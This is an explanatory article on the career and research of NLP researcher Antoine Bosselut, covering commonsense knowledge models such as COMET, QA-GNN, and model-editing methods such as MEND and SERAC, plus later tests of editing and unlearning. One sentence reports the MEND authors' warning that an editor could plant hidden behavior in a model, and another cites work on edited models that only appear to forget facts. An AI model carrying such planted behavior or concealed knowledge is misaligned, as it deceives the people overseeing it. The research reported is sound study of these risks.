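# Antoine Bosselut: career, research and public views on AI

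## Doctoral work on commonsense knowledge at the University of Washington, to 2020

Antoine Bosselut is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He is an assistant professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, where he leads the Natural Language Processing Lab. He also co-leads Apertus, Switzerland's open language model. His website lists an electrical engineering degree from McGill University in Montreal, a doctorate in computer science from the University of Washington in Seattle, and postdoctoral research at Stanford University. He finished the doctorate in 2020. The research funder Schmidt Sciences says in its profile *Antoine Bosselut* that he was also a young investigator at the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle. He moved to EPFL in September 2021.

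His doctoral work concerned commonsense knowledge, the everyday facts that people rarely state because everyone already knows them. His thesis, *Understanding Natural Language with Commonsense Knowledge Representation, Reasoning, and Simulation* (Bosselut, 2020), opens with the example of a remark that it is raining. Anyone who hears it infers, without being told, that people should take an umbrella, that roads will be slippery, that heavier traffic may make them late and that rain boots are a better choice than sandals.

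One way to give a machine such facts is to store them in a knowledge graph, which links things or events by named relations. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a large free graph of this kind, in which the fact that a dog has a tail is written as (dog, HasA, tail). That version used 36 core relations and held over 21 million links drawn from volunteers, online games, dictionaries and other databases.

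A language model gets its facts differently. It is a neural network that learns to predict text, and training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, until its predictions improve. It assigns a probability to a sequence of words by predicting each word from the ones before it:

$$P(x_0,\dots,x_N)=P(x_0)\prod_{n=1}^{N}P(x_n\mid x_{<n})$$

Whatever facts help with the prediction end up somewhere in the parameters, where nobody can easily look them up.

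Bosselut argued that neither knowledge graphs nor language models were enough alone. People cannot feasibly write down a fact for every situation that a text might describe, and matching words to entries in a graph ignores their context, so a search based on a sentence about having to wake up early may return the fact that a wake is a vigil for the dead. Language models covered far more situations, but their behavior was opaque, they often failed on unfamiliar inputs, and they absorbed the biases of their training text. In his thesis, Bosselut therefore looked for ways to combine the two.

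### The doctorate and its strands

Bosselut's adviser was Yejin Choi, whom he thanked in his thesis for six years of guidance. An early student page at the University of Washington describes an interest in common sense across language and vision, and lists a 2016 paper on learning the typical structure of events from photo albums. By 2020 his work focused on text. The thesis title names representation, reasoning and simulation. Representation means putting commonsense facts into a form a machine can use, reasoning means chaining those facts together to understand a situation, and simulation means tracking how the world changes as a text goes on. Another study used reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, to get a recipe-writing program to put its steps in a sensible order.

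Simulation came first. A recipe that tells the cook to add blueberries to a muffin mix and bake it does not mention that the blueberries are now in the oven and getting hotter. Bosselut, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating Action Dynamics with Neural Process Networks*, which they presented at a conference in 2018, built a network to infer such changes. Each ingredient has a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its current state, and each of 384 cooking actions has a vector of its own. For every sentence the network selects the actions and the ingredients involved and computes a proposed new state, *k*. It then updates each ingredient *i*:

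$$e_i^{\text{new}}=e_i+a_i\,(k-e_i)$$

Here *e* is the ingredient's state and *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the sentence affects it. At 0 the state does not change, and at 1 the new state replaces the old one. The network can carry over its selection of ingredients from the previous sentence, so "bake 5–7 minutes" can still act on a dough that it does not mention. The network uses *k* to predict the ingredient's resulting location, cookedness, temperature, composition, shape and cleanliness. Crowdworkers had recorded what each action does (slicing separates food, braising leaves it cooked and hot), and training on 65,816 recipes used errors in the predictions to adjust the action vectors.

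The network modestly outperformed an adapted version of an earlier memory network. On F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed items against false ones, it reached 55.4 at picking out the affected ingredients, against 48.6 for the adapted network, and 44.7 against 42.3 at identifying state changes. It had more trouble with mixtures, recovering 74.9% of ingredients that were still separate but only 20.5% of those already combined with others. When a recipe said to top the pizza with jalapeños, it selected the jalapeños but missed the crust, sauce, cheese and chicken that already made up the pizza.

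### COMET

The recipe network depended on a closed list of actions and effects. COMET, short for "commonsense transformers", instead used a language model to generate facts in ordinary phrases. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) started from GPT, an early OpenAI language model already trained on a large body of text. They trained it further on triples from two existing graphs separately, using 100,000 from ConceptNet and about 710,000 from ATOMIC.

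*ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of the same name, which holds 877,108 triples about everyday events. Bosselut was not an author, though several of his COMET co-authors were. The triples fall under nine relations that cover causes, effects, reactions and how others see a person. The team collected about 24,000 event phrases from stories, books and other sources and asked crowdworkers what would probably come before and after each one. For "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment", the answers include that X wanted to be nice (the relation *xIntent*) and that Y will feel flattered (*oReact*). Sap and colleagues asked people rather than mining text because text leaves out much of what everybody knows.

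Take the ConceptNet triple (take a nap, Causes, have energy). COMET's input is a single row of words: the subject "take a nap", then the relation, which the authors spelled out in plain English, then the object "have energy", with filler symbols separating the parts. Each word enters as a vector plus a second vector that marks its position in the row. The model has to predict the object from what stands before it, and training minimizes the loss

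$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{x_t\in X^{o}}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where *X*<sup>o</sup> is the set of words in the object. Only those words count towards the loss. Suppose that, after "take a nap causes", the model gives "have" a probability of 0.2, and then gives "energy" a probability of 0.5. The loss for this triple is −(ln 0.2 + ln 0.5), or about 2.3. Training nudges the parameters so that both probabilities rise and the loss falls towards zero.

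To produce a new fact, a user supplies a subject and a relation, and the model generates the object. It computes a probability for every possible next word. In the simplest procedure, greedy decoding, it appends the most probable word and repeats until the phrase is complete. It can also keep several candidate phrases and return them all. The subject can be any phrase, even one that isn't in the graph.

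Human raters accepted 77.5% of COMET's greedy outputs for ATOMIC, compared with 86.2% of ATOMIC's own human-written triples. For ConceptNet, they accepted 91.7% of COMET's outputs. When the model had to give ten answers for each ATOMIC event and relation instead of one, acceptance fell to 56.5%, still above the best earlier model's 47.9%. Part of the fall is an artifact, because when the right answer is "none", nine of the ten candidates are bound to be wrong. The single-answer score also varied by relation, from 53% for effects on the person who acts to 92% for that person's emotional reactions.

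Every ATOMIC triple that COMET generated in the test was new, but only because the test used events that were absent from training. By a stricter measure, 9.7% of the generated objects had not appeared in the training data. On ConceptNet, 59.25% of the triples were new but only 3.75% had a new object, so the model was mostly making new links between phrases already in the graph. Some new triples were shortened versions of training examples, such as a doctor can "save life", where the training data had "save person life". Bosselut and colleagues compared wordings to check for this and found that over three quarters of the novel triples in their ConceptNet development set differed substantially from the nearest training example.

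COMET seems to have drawn much of the knowledge in its new facts from GPT's earlier training on ordinary text, and to have learned from the triples what form an answer should take. The only training triple about mangoes related them to salsa, yet COMET generated (mango, IsA, fruit). A copy of the model without GPT's earlier training generated (mango, IsA, spice), a fair guess from the salsa triple alone. Across ConceptNet, raters gave that copy a score of 83.5%, against 91.7% for the full model.

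### From looking facts up to generating them

COMET used a knowledge graph to train a model that generated facts when a program needed them. Earlier systems searched a fixed graph and could return only what someone had put there.

The reasoning strand of the thesis put this to use. Bosselut, Le Bras and Choi (2019), in *Dynamic Neuro-Symbolic Knowledge Graph Construction for Zero-shot Commonsense Question Answering*, gave the example of people who "went to the club". A search of a fixed graph may return facts about a club as a blunt weapon, whereas COMET takes in the whole sentence and can generate inferences that fit it. Their system answers multiple-choice questions about a short situation. It first has COMET generate inferences about the situation, then links every candidate answer both to the situation itself and to each inference, which makes a small graph for that one question. The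 link between an inference *g* and an answer *a*, given the question *q*, gets the score

$$\phi_{ga}=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{s=1}^{|a|}\bigl[\log P(y_s\mid y_{<s},g,q)-\log P(y_s\mid y_{<s},q)\bigr]$$

where the *y*'s are the words of the answer. The subtracted term is the answer's probability from the question alone. Without it, "happy" would win too many questions about feelings simply because it is a common answer. The system adds a score for how confident COMET was in the inference, combines the paths that lead to each answer, and picks the answer with the highest total.

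On SocialIQA, a set of three-choice questions about social situations, using COMET to generate intermediate inferences got 52.6% right without any training on the questions. Using COMET to score the answers directly got 49.0%, and the best plain language model got 42.5% on the test questions. Guessing gives 33.3%. RoBERTa, a language model trained on SocialIQA's own questions, got 77.0%, and people got 84.4%. The intermediate inferences helped by less than four points, and their main advantage was that a person could read the path behind an answer. Bosselut continued working on the problem at Stanford, where he combined language models with knowledge graphs for question answering. He also spoke publicly about machines and common sense in 2021.

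Some of the facts COMET generates are false. Its randomly chosen outputs included the claims that dust is located in a fridge, that a finger is located at "your finger", and that someone who spoils a person rotten does it "to be mean". A fixed graph has errors too, but an editor can find and delete them. COMET generates a fact only when someone asks for it, with no guarantee that it is true. Bosselut and colleagues suggested having people confirm the model's output. Even a plausible inference can lead to a wrong answer. In one SocialIQA example, Taylor is close to winning a game and runs for home plate. The generated inference that Taylor wants to celebrate favors the answer "celebrate the win", but the correct answer is that Taylor wanted to score.

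### Later tests of the idea

Language models were growing quickly, and by 2020 it was reasonable to ask whether a large enough model still needed a knowledge graph. *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula et al., 2020), which Bosselut co-authored, addressed this question with a new edition of the graph. The new graph has 1.33 million triples under 23 relations, and adds physical facts and the order of events to the social material. The team chose relations that language models handled badly. One of these, *HinderedBy*, records what might prevent an event. For example, a plan to adopt a cat may fail because the person is allergic to cats.

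They compared COMET with GPT-3, then the largest pretrained language model, on subjects absent from COMET's training data. Raters accepted 84.5% of the facts from the best COMET model and 73.0% of those from GPT-3, which had over 400 times as many parameters. The comparison was uneven because GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt, while COMET had been trained on the graph. It still showed that a small model trained on good examples could outperform a much larger one without that training. The same training raised the acceptance rate for GPT-2 XL, an older model, from 36.6% to 72.5%. The quality of the training graph mattered more than its size. When the team trained COMET on TransOMCS, a graph of 18 million triples that software had extracted from web text, raters accepted only about a quarter of its output.

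The subjects in the test set were new to COMET, so any facts it produced about them must have come from its original training on text. Hwang and colleagues suggested that COMET might be more an "interface" for retrieving facts already in the parameters than a way of learning facts, and left it to later work to separate the two.

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) showed in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, a project that did not include Bosselut, that a large model could write a commonsense knowledge graph from what it had already learned. They prompted GPT-3 with sample events, had it produce 165,000 more, and then had it complete each one under seven of ATOMIC's relations. This gave 6.5 million triples for about $6,000, while they estimated that the comparable human-written part of the 2020 graph cost about $40,000. Raters accepted 78.5% of the machine-written triples and 86.8% of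 the human-written ones.

To remove false facts, the team collected human verdicts on 10,000 of the triples and used them to train a "critic", a second model that estimates whether a triple is acceptable. Discarding everything below a strict cutoff left 2.5 million triples, of which raters accepted 96.4%, so the filtered graph was both larger and more accurate than the human-written one. A COMET-style model scored 87.5% after training on the filtered graph and 81.5% after training on the human-written one, while GPT-3 itself scored 73.3%. These percentages are safest to compare within a single paper. Hwang and colleagues' raters had accepted 91.3% of the 2020 graph, but their sample covered all 23 relations. The new result applied only to seven relations about causes and effects, for which people now checked a sample of the facts instead of writing them.

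Two years later West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), again without Bosselut, also dropped the fixed list of relations in *NovaCOMET* and used free-form questions such as "What will happen next?" instead. OpenAI's models wrote about 2.2 million entries for roughly $400. West and colleagues acknowledged that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had by then shown "remarkable commonsense ability". They argued for a separate graph and an open model because outsiders could not examine the closed systems' training data, and so could not tell how much of a good test score was due to test questions appearing in that data.

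## Stanford and the editing of language models, 2020 to 2022

As a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, Bosselut was a member of the natural language processing group and SNAP, which studies networks, and worked with Jure Leskovec and Christopher Manning, according to his website. Percy Liang, also at Stanford, co-wrote some of the papers. Before joining EPFL, Bosselut was also a young investigator at the Allen Institute for AI, where he worked on the Mosaic project, according to his EPFL profile.

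During this period, Bosselut worked on how a language model can use facts from a knowledge graph to answer questions, and on how to change a fact stored in a model's parameters.

### QA-GNN

*QA-GNN* (Yasunaga, Ren, Bosselut, Liang and Leskovec, 2021) described a system for answering multiple-choice questions that joins the language model RoBERTa to ConceptNet. Unlike COMET, which generated facts on demand, the system went back to searching a fixed graph, and was designed to pick out the few facts in it that matter for a given question.

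For each answer choice, the system finds the ConceptNet concepts that the question and answer mention, then retrieves the nodes on paths of up to two links between them. Many of these nodes are irrelevant to the question, such as "holiday" and "river bank" in one example. To filter them, the system appends each node's name to the question and answer, and the language model estimates how probable the name is in that context. The system keeps the 200 nodes with the highest scores.

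Next it adds a node for the text of the question and answer, and links it to the things the text mentions. A graph neural network then passes messages along all the links. In every round, each node *t* gathers messages from its neighbors and from itself and updates its vector *h*:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)}=f\Bigl(\sum_{s}\alpha_{st}\,m_{st}\Bigr)+h_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here *m* is the message from node *s*, *α* is the weight the network gives that message, and *f* is a small neural network. The message depends on the kind of link, and the weight depends partly on the relevance scores. After five rounds, information has traveled from the text into the graph and back. The system scores each answer using the text and the graph together and picks the one with the highest score.

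On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions, QA-GNN got 73.4% right, compared with 68.7% for RoBERTa alone and 71.1% for the best earlier system of the same kind. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy rose from 64.8% to 67.8%, a gain only slightly larger than the variation in QA-GNN's score between runs. With relevant science facts added to the text, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 82.8%. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, using a medical graph, the gain was under one point. UnifiedQA, a language model with no graph but about 30 times larger and trained on more data, beat QA-GNN on the official CommonsenseQA test by 79.1% to 76.1%.

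Yasunaga and colleagues were especially interested in questions with negation. For a question about what a round brush is an example of if it is not used for hair, RoBERTa predicted "hair brush" and QA-GNN predicted "art supply". QA-GNN raised accuracy on questions containing words such as "not" from 54.2% to 58.8%, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers removed the links between the text node and the graph. QA-GNN still gave the wrong answer to a question with a double negative.

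They took these results as a sign of structured reasoning. A few months later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) offered a simpler explanation in *GNN is a Counter?*. They pruned QA-GNN and two similar systems to see which parts the accuracy depended on, and found that the vectors describing what each node was could be discarded. They then built a replacement that keeps a single number per node and in effect counts the links of each kind in the retrieved graph. It had about 3,000 trainable parameters, against 2.8 million in QA-GNN's graph network, and scored higher on both CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. The graph evidently supplied useful information, but much of the benefit may have come from how many links of each kind joined the question to the answer. Zhang, Bosselut, Manning and colleagues continued the work on combining text and graph in *GreaseLM*.

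### Why edit a model

Someone can correct a fact in a knowledge graph by editing a triple, but a language model has no such entry to edit. If it learned from text written before July 2019, it might still name Theresa May as the British prime minister, and retraining it to fix one answer takes far too much computation. Training it a little more on just the corrected answer takes little computation, but the model tends to overfit. It may learn the new answer only for the exact wording of the question, or start giving different answers to unrelated questions.

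Model editing means changing a trained model's answers about a chosen fact without retraining it or changing its other answers. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2021), whose five authors included Bosselut and Manning, sets three tests for an edit. After an edit about the UK prime minister, for example, the model should answer "Boris Johnson" to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" (reliability) and to "Who is the UK PM?" (generality), while its answer to "What sports team does Messi play for?" should stay the same (locality).

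### MEND

Their method, MEND, starts from the gradient that ordinary training would use. The gradient gives how quickly the loss changes as each parameter changes, and a training step moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. MEND trains small editor networks to turn this gradient into a more targeted change.

The obstacle is the size of the gradient. If a layer multiplies an input vector *u* by a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of weights *W*, its gradient has one entry per weight, or about 16.8 million. Even a simple editor, a single linear map from those entries to two vectors of 4,096 numbers, would need about 137 billion parameters, while the largest model that Mitchell and colleagues edited had 11 billion.

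MEND gets around this with a fact about how such gradients arise. Write *z* = *Wu* for the layer's output, and *δ* for the gradient of the loss with respect to *z*. Each weight *W<sub>ij</sub>* affects only the output *z<sub>i</sub>*, and does so in proportion to the input *u<sub>j</sub>*, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}=\delta_i\,u_j,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla_W L=\delta\,u^{\top}$$

The gradient matrix is the outer product of two vectors, which means every entry of one is multiplied by every entry of the other. If *u* = (1, 2) and *δ* = (3, −1), the gradient has the rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). In the large layer, two vectors with 8,192 numbers between them contain all the information in the matrix's 16.8 million entries. A text of several words gives one such pair of vectors for each position in the text, and the full gradient is the sum of their products. MEND handles each pair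 separately and adds up the results.

The editor network takes in *u* and *δ* and produces two new vectors of the same lengths, which give the edited weights:

$$\tilde W = W-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\,\tilde u^{\top}$$

The step size *α* is also learned. Before training, the editor passes its inputs through unchanged, so it starts close to an ordinary gradient step, and training then improves on it. When Mitchell and colleagues started the editor from random values instead, the success rate in a text-generation test fell from 86% to 27%.

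Each step of the editor's training uses a fact to change, a rephrased question *x′* with the desired answer *y′*, and an unrelated input *x*<sub>loc</sub>. The editor makes the edit, and training then adjusts the editor to reduce

$$L=-0.1\,\log p_{\text{new}}(y'\mid x')+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{loc}})\bigr)$$

The first term is small when the edited model gives the new answer to the rephrased question. The KL term measures how much the model's predictions for the unrelated input have changed, and is zero if they have not. The original model stays fixed during this training, which takes less than a day on a single graphics processor even for a model with over 10 billion parameters. Once trained, the editor can make a new correction in one step.

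Mitchell and colleagues measured success as the share of correct answers to the edited questions and their rephrasings. On a version of the language model T5 with 2.8 billion parameters, MEND scored 88% and ordinary fine-tuning 58%. On the 11-billion-parameter version, MEND scored 89% and fine-tuning 87%. On GPT-J, a text generator with 6 billion parameters, MEND scored 88% and fine-tuning 80%. Fine-tuning also did about four times as much damage to GPT-J's predictions of other text. KnowledgeEditor, an earlier trained editor, scored 4% or less on all the large models.

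The edits sometimes changed answers that should have stayed the same. After an edit that made the model name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also named him as vice president. Mitchell and colleagues attributed this to training on unrelated inputs that were too easy, since a random question is seldom close to the edited fact. Their tests also did not check whether an edit changed the model's answers about facts it implied, such as whether Boris Johnson was a private citizen. They also warned that the people who maintain a model could use an editor to plant hidden behavior in it.

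### SERAC

MEND appeared in October 2021 and its successor, SERAC, in June 2022, both after Bosselut had moved to EPFL. But MEND lists all five authors at Stanford. SERAC, by the same five people, lists Bosselut at EPFL and the others at Stanford.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) built SERAC, described in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, because they suspected that the gradient was a poor guide to which questions an edit should affect. SERAC stores each edit as text in a memory and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When a question comes in, a classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit is relevant to it. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a small second model, the "counterfactual model", answers using the question and that edit. Otherwise the original model answers.

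If the memory holds an edit about Boris Johnson, for example, the classifier should recognize "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" as related and leave a question about Messi to the original model. The developers train the classifier on related and unrelated pairs of edits and questions, and separately train the counterfactual model to answer the related questions. Neither component needs access to the original model's parameters, so one trained editor can work with several models.

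Mitchell and colleagues compared the methods on a version of T5 with 770 million parameters, making ten edits at once. Disruption here means the share of out-of-scope questions that the edited model answered differently from the original.

| Test | Measure | MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | Edit success | 82.3% | 98.6% |
| Rephrased questions | Disruption | 18.7% | 0.9% |
| Harder questions | Edit success | 47.8% | 91.3% |
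| Harder questions | Disruption | 25.5% | 2.8% |

The harder set added questions whose answers follow from the edit, and unrelated questions that closely resemble it. On a fact-checking task, SERAC's edit success was 87.7%, while every other method stayed near chance. However, SERAC changed more answers it should have left alone than MEND did (5.1% against 2.1%).

The gap widened with more edits. At 75 simultaneous edits, SERAC's performance had barely declined, whereas MEND's disruption exceeded its success. The MEND paper had reported better results under different conditions, with 78% success at 75 edits and a loss of about one point of accuracy. In that earlier experiment, MEND had trained on batches of 75 edits and worked on a smaller model. In the later one, it had trained on one or ten edits at a time, and the test counted any changed answer as damage, even if the old answer was wrong.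 MEND therefore seems to have performed poorly when given more edits than it had trained for, which is a weakness when nobody knows in advance how many corrections a model will need.

Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from the classifier. Of the harder questions that an edit should affect, the classifier identified 85.5% as related to the edit, while the counterfactual model answered 98.7% correctly when given the right edit. The memory also grows with every correction, though at about 3 kilobytes per edit it takes up little space at first.

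### Later tests of editing

Many other editing methods followed, and by 2024 papers routinely reported success rates near 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) suspected that the tests were too easy. They took questions that models had answered wrongly, used six methods to correct the answers one at a time, and then asked the questions again as in an ordinary question-answering test. On Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average success rate was 38.5%. MEND scored 94.2% on the usual editing test and 33.3% on the realistic one.

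Two features of the older tests explained most of the difference. Testers had given the model the correct preceding words at each step of its answer, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. They had also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When an edited model was asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics and left to finish on its own, it gave Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name and then kept repeating it.

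Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 corrections one after another, as the maintainer of a working model might. MEND's success rate fell to zero on both models tested, and so did its score on unrelated questions. MEND was designed for one edit or one batch applied all at once, but most of the newer methods were nearly useless too. The best of them, a form of fine-tuning, averaged 40.5%.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern and proposed a reason for it. Activity inside a model varies much more along some directions than others. In one layer of Llama 3.1, the strongest direction outweighed the weakest by a factor of about 128 million. An edit that adds a small shift in a weak direction can overwhelm the existing signal, and further edits add to the damage. Ren and colleagues call this a falsifiable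 hypothesis and do not reject parameter editing altogether. In their experiments, though, every method that changed parameters performed worse than a simple one that retrieved relevant stored facts and gave them to the model with the question.

Looking up stored facts, which is close to SERAC's approach, also worked on real data. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on over 500,000 questions drawn from changes to Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Methods that rewrote selected weights broke down within a few hundred updates. Looking up facts answered the updated questions nearly perfectly but took up to twice as long to run. It did little for questions that needed two facts together, such as which company makes the product that podcasts are named after, because the search found both facts only about 10% of the time.

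Newer parameter editors may damage models less. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that three of them largely preserved a model's scores on five language-understanding tasks through 30,000 edits. But *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) found that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and method fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The edits themselves still had a 100% success rate, so checking only the corrected facts would not have revealed the damage.

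The evidence therefore favors storing factual corrections outside the model and looking them up, at least when there are many. This does not help someone who wants to remove a fact, for instance because it is private or dangerous. SERAC can override an old answer, but the original model still contains it, and anyone with the parameters can run that model without the memory.

Removal therefore has to change the parameters. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) found that editing methods were strong competitors to purpose-built deletion methods for facts that a model had learned in its original training. It is harder to be sure that a fact is gone. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes models that seemed to have forgotten something while some of their internal components stayed active for it, so it might resurface. At EPFL, Bosselut studied where a model keeps a particular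 fact by searching for the subnetworks responsible.

Later edits can also partly undo a deletion. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment that erased a fact about Eiffel from a small language model, raising the model's loss on that fact from 0.05 to 8.91. After two unrelated facts were also deleted, the loss fell to 4.85. The fact was still much less accessible than it was originally, but a deletion that passes a check may need checking again after every later edit.

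## The EPFL laboratory, its research and its students, 2021 to 2026

Bosselut moved to EPFL in September 2021 and set up the Natural Language Processing Lab. His EPFL profile describes the lab's subject as systems that can "model, represent, and reason about human and world knowledge", which is close to the subject of his thesis. The lab's early papers were also close to that subject. EPFL's directory entry for the group, *NLP*, lists kogito, a toolkit for generating commonsense inferences, and PeaCoK, a collection of commonsense knowledge about personas for use in stories and dialogue. It also lists work on how planted disinformation can mislead automated fact-checkers.

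Bosselut teaches a course on modern natural language processing and a seminar in which students read, review and write research papers. In August 2026 his profile listed twelve current doctoral students. Badr AlKhamissi led work on the MiCRo model, Deniz Bayazit was first author on a study of where models store facts, and Zeming Chen worked on both. The others were Angelika Romanou, Auguste Poiroux, Ayush Kumar Tarun, Ilia Mahrooghi, Madhur Panwar, Maria Grandury, Mete Ismayilzada, Molly Rose Petersen and Sepideh Mamooler. Shaobo Cui, whom he co-supervised, graduated in 2025, and Silin Gao graduated in 2026.

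The profile still listed him as an assistant professor that August. The ETH Board, which appoints professors at both institutes, did not list him among the EPFL promotions in *10 new professors appointed at ETH Zurich and EPFL* (2026), published in July.

Forbes put Bosselut on its 30 Under 30 list for science and healthcare in 2021, and ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, made him an ELLIS Scholar in 2024. In 2025 he received a €1.5 million Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), a grant for researchers early in their independent careers. That year he also received an AI2050 Early Career Fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, which EPFL (2025) reported as worth $500,000 over three years. Both awards fund work on languages that current models handle badly.

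The lab has also worked on medical language models, beginning with Meditron in 2023. EPFL describes the more recent MeditronFO as the first fully open framework for building such models. "Fully open" means outsiders can get the training data and code as well as the finished model, so a hospital could in principle check what data a model was trained on.

### Where a model keeps a fact

MEND and SERAC change a model's answers without establishing where the old answers came from. At EPFL, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) looked for that source in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. They hypothesized that a limited subset of a model's parameters, called a subnetwork, encodes any given piece of relational knowledge. If so, deleting that subnetwork should remove the chosen facts and very little else.

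They worked with GPT-2, a family of OpenAI models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. To test for a triple such as (house, IsA, building), they turned it into the sentence "A house is a ___" and measured the probability the model assigned to "building".

Trying every possible subset of millions of weights is out of the question, so the method learns which ones to remove. It leaves the weights at their original values and gives each weight *i* a new trainable number, *l<sub>i</sub>*, which it turns into a score between 0 and 1:

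$$s_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{l_i-\log(\log u_1/\log u_2)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *σ* is the function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are random numbers, and *τ* controls how sharply the scores separate. When the two random numbers are equal, the noise is zero, and with *τ* = 1 a weight with *l* = 2 scores 0.88 while one with *l* = −3 scores 0.05. A weight that scores above 0.5 belongs to the subnetwork, and the method sets it to zero in the rest of the model. The noise moves borderline weights in and out of the subnetwork during training, so different combinations are tried. Rounding a score to 0 or 1 removes the slope that training needs, so the method runs the model with the rounded value and calculates the adjustments from the unrounded score.

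What training minimizes is a weighted sum of four terms. Write *f* for the original model, *f*<sub>cut</sub> for the model after the removal, and *U* for a distribution that gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,f_{\text{cut}})_{\text{target}}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,f_{\text{cut}})_{\text{other facts}}+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,f_{\text{cut}})_{\text{text}}+\frac{\lambda_4}{|\theta|}\sum_i\sigma(l_i)$$

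The first term pushes the cut model towards being unable to predict how the target sentences end. Wrecking the model would easily satisfy this term alone, as would making it unable to finish any sentence of the form "A house is a ___". The second and third terms prevent this by penalizing changes in the model's predictions for other facts and for ordinary text, much as MEND's training penalized changes to unrelated answers. The last term keeps the subnetwork small.

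Bayazit and colleagues built ten small sets of target facts, each by starting from a randomly chosen concept and following its links to others. Seven sets came from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and held 11 to 19 facts each. The other three, on fruit, the sun and swimming, came from ConceptNet and held 36 to 40 each. They searched only the upper half of the model's layers, because earlier studies had found that the lower layers handle basic features of language.

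They scored the result by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. A higher figure means the model gives the right word a lower probability. Before the removals, the smallest GPT-2's perplexity, averaged over the WordNet sets, was 162.4 on the target facts, 73.2 on other facts and 37.7 on ordinary text. The removals changed these figures as follows.

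| What was removed | Share removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights chosen by the search | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Whole neurons chosen by the search | 4.7% | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Weights chosen at random | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |

Removing the weights selected by the trained mask did nearly all of its damage to the target facts, while removing random weights did slight damage everywhere. Across the sizes of GPT-2, removing the selected weights raised perplexity on the target facts by an average of 253% to 5,589%. Removing whole neurons, each with all the weights connected to it, suppressed the target facts a little more but also harmed other facts. That fits a common view in the field that one neuron often takes part in several unrelated behaviors.

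Many of these "facts" were only weak tendencies even before the removal, though. The small model's starting perplexity of 162 means that it gave the right word a probability of about 0.6%, and on average it ranked that word about 45th. The larger models gave the right word a higher probability, but their perplexity on the three sets used to compare sizes was still between about 60 and 125.

Even in the smallest model, the subnetwork contains several hundred thousand weights, 1.4% of those in half the layers, for fewer than twenty triples. A part can also be necessary for producing a fact without storing it, just as cutting a lamp's cord puts out the light. The experiment shows that the model depends on these weights to express the facts, but it is weaker evidence that the weights store them.

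The test of "other facts" may also have been too easy. To keep the targets from leaking into the comparison, Bayazit and colleagues left out every triple that shared an entity with any target set. The near-zero change in the table therefore covers only facts about other entities. If the method removes the fact that a café is a restaurant, this comparison cannot show whether it also removes the fact that a café serves coffee. MEND's training had a similar weakness.

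Model editing gives a model a new answer and can change any weights that help. The mask can only switch existing weights off, so any behavior that changes must have depended on those weights. The mask is therefore better for studying a model than for correcting one, because it supplies no new answer.

Removing a subnetwork could still be useful for deleting knowledge, because someone who downloads the cut model does not get the missing weights. In a related test, Bayazit and colleagues removed subnetworks from models and then trained the models on CommonsenseQA with methods that adjust only a small number of parameters. The models had trouble with questions that needed the removed knowledge, so this light retraining did not fully restore it. Full retraining is a harder test, and Lo and colleagues found in 2024 that models can relearn removed concepts.

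### MiCRo

Searching a finished model for its parts is laborious, and the parts may not be neatly separated. An alternative is to build the divisions in from the start. AlKhamissi led a project that did this, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), with De Sabbata, Tuckute, Chen, Schrimpf and Bosselut. Bosselut's lab and Martin Schrimpf's NeuroAI Lab at EPFL developed the model, MiCRo, and the team presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations. Greta Tuckute, a neuroscientist from Harvard and MIT, advised on which regions of the human brain respond to which kinds of problem.

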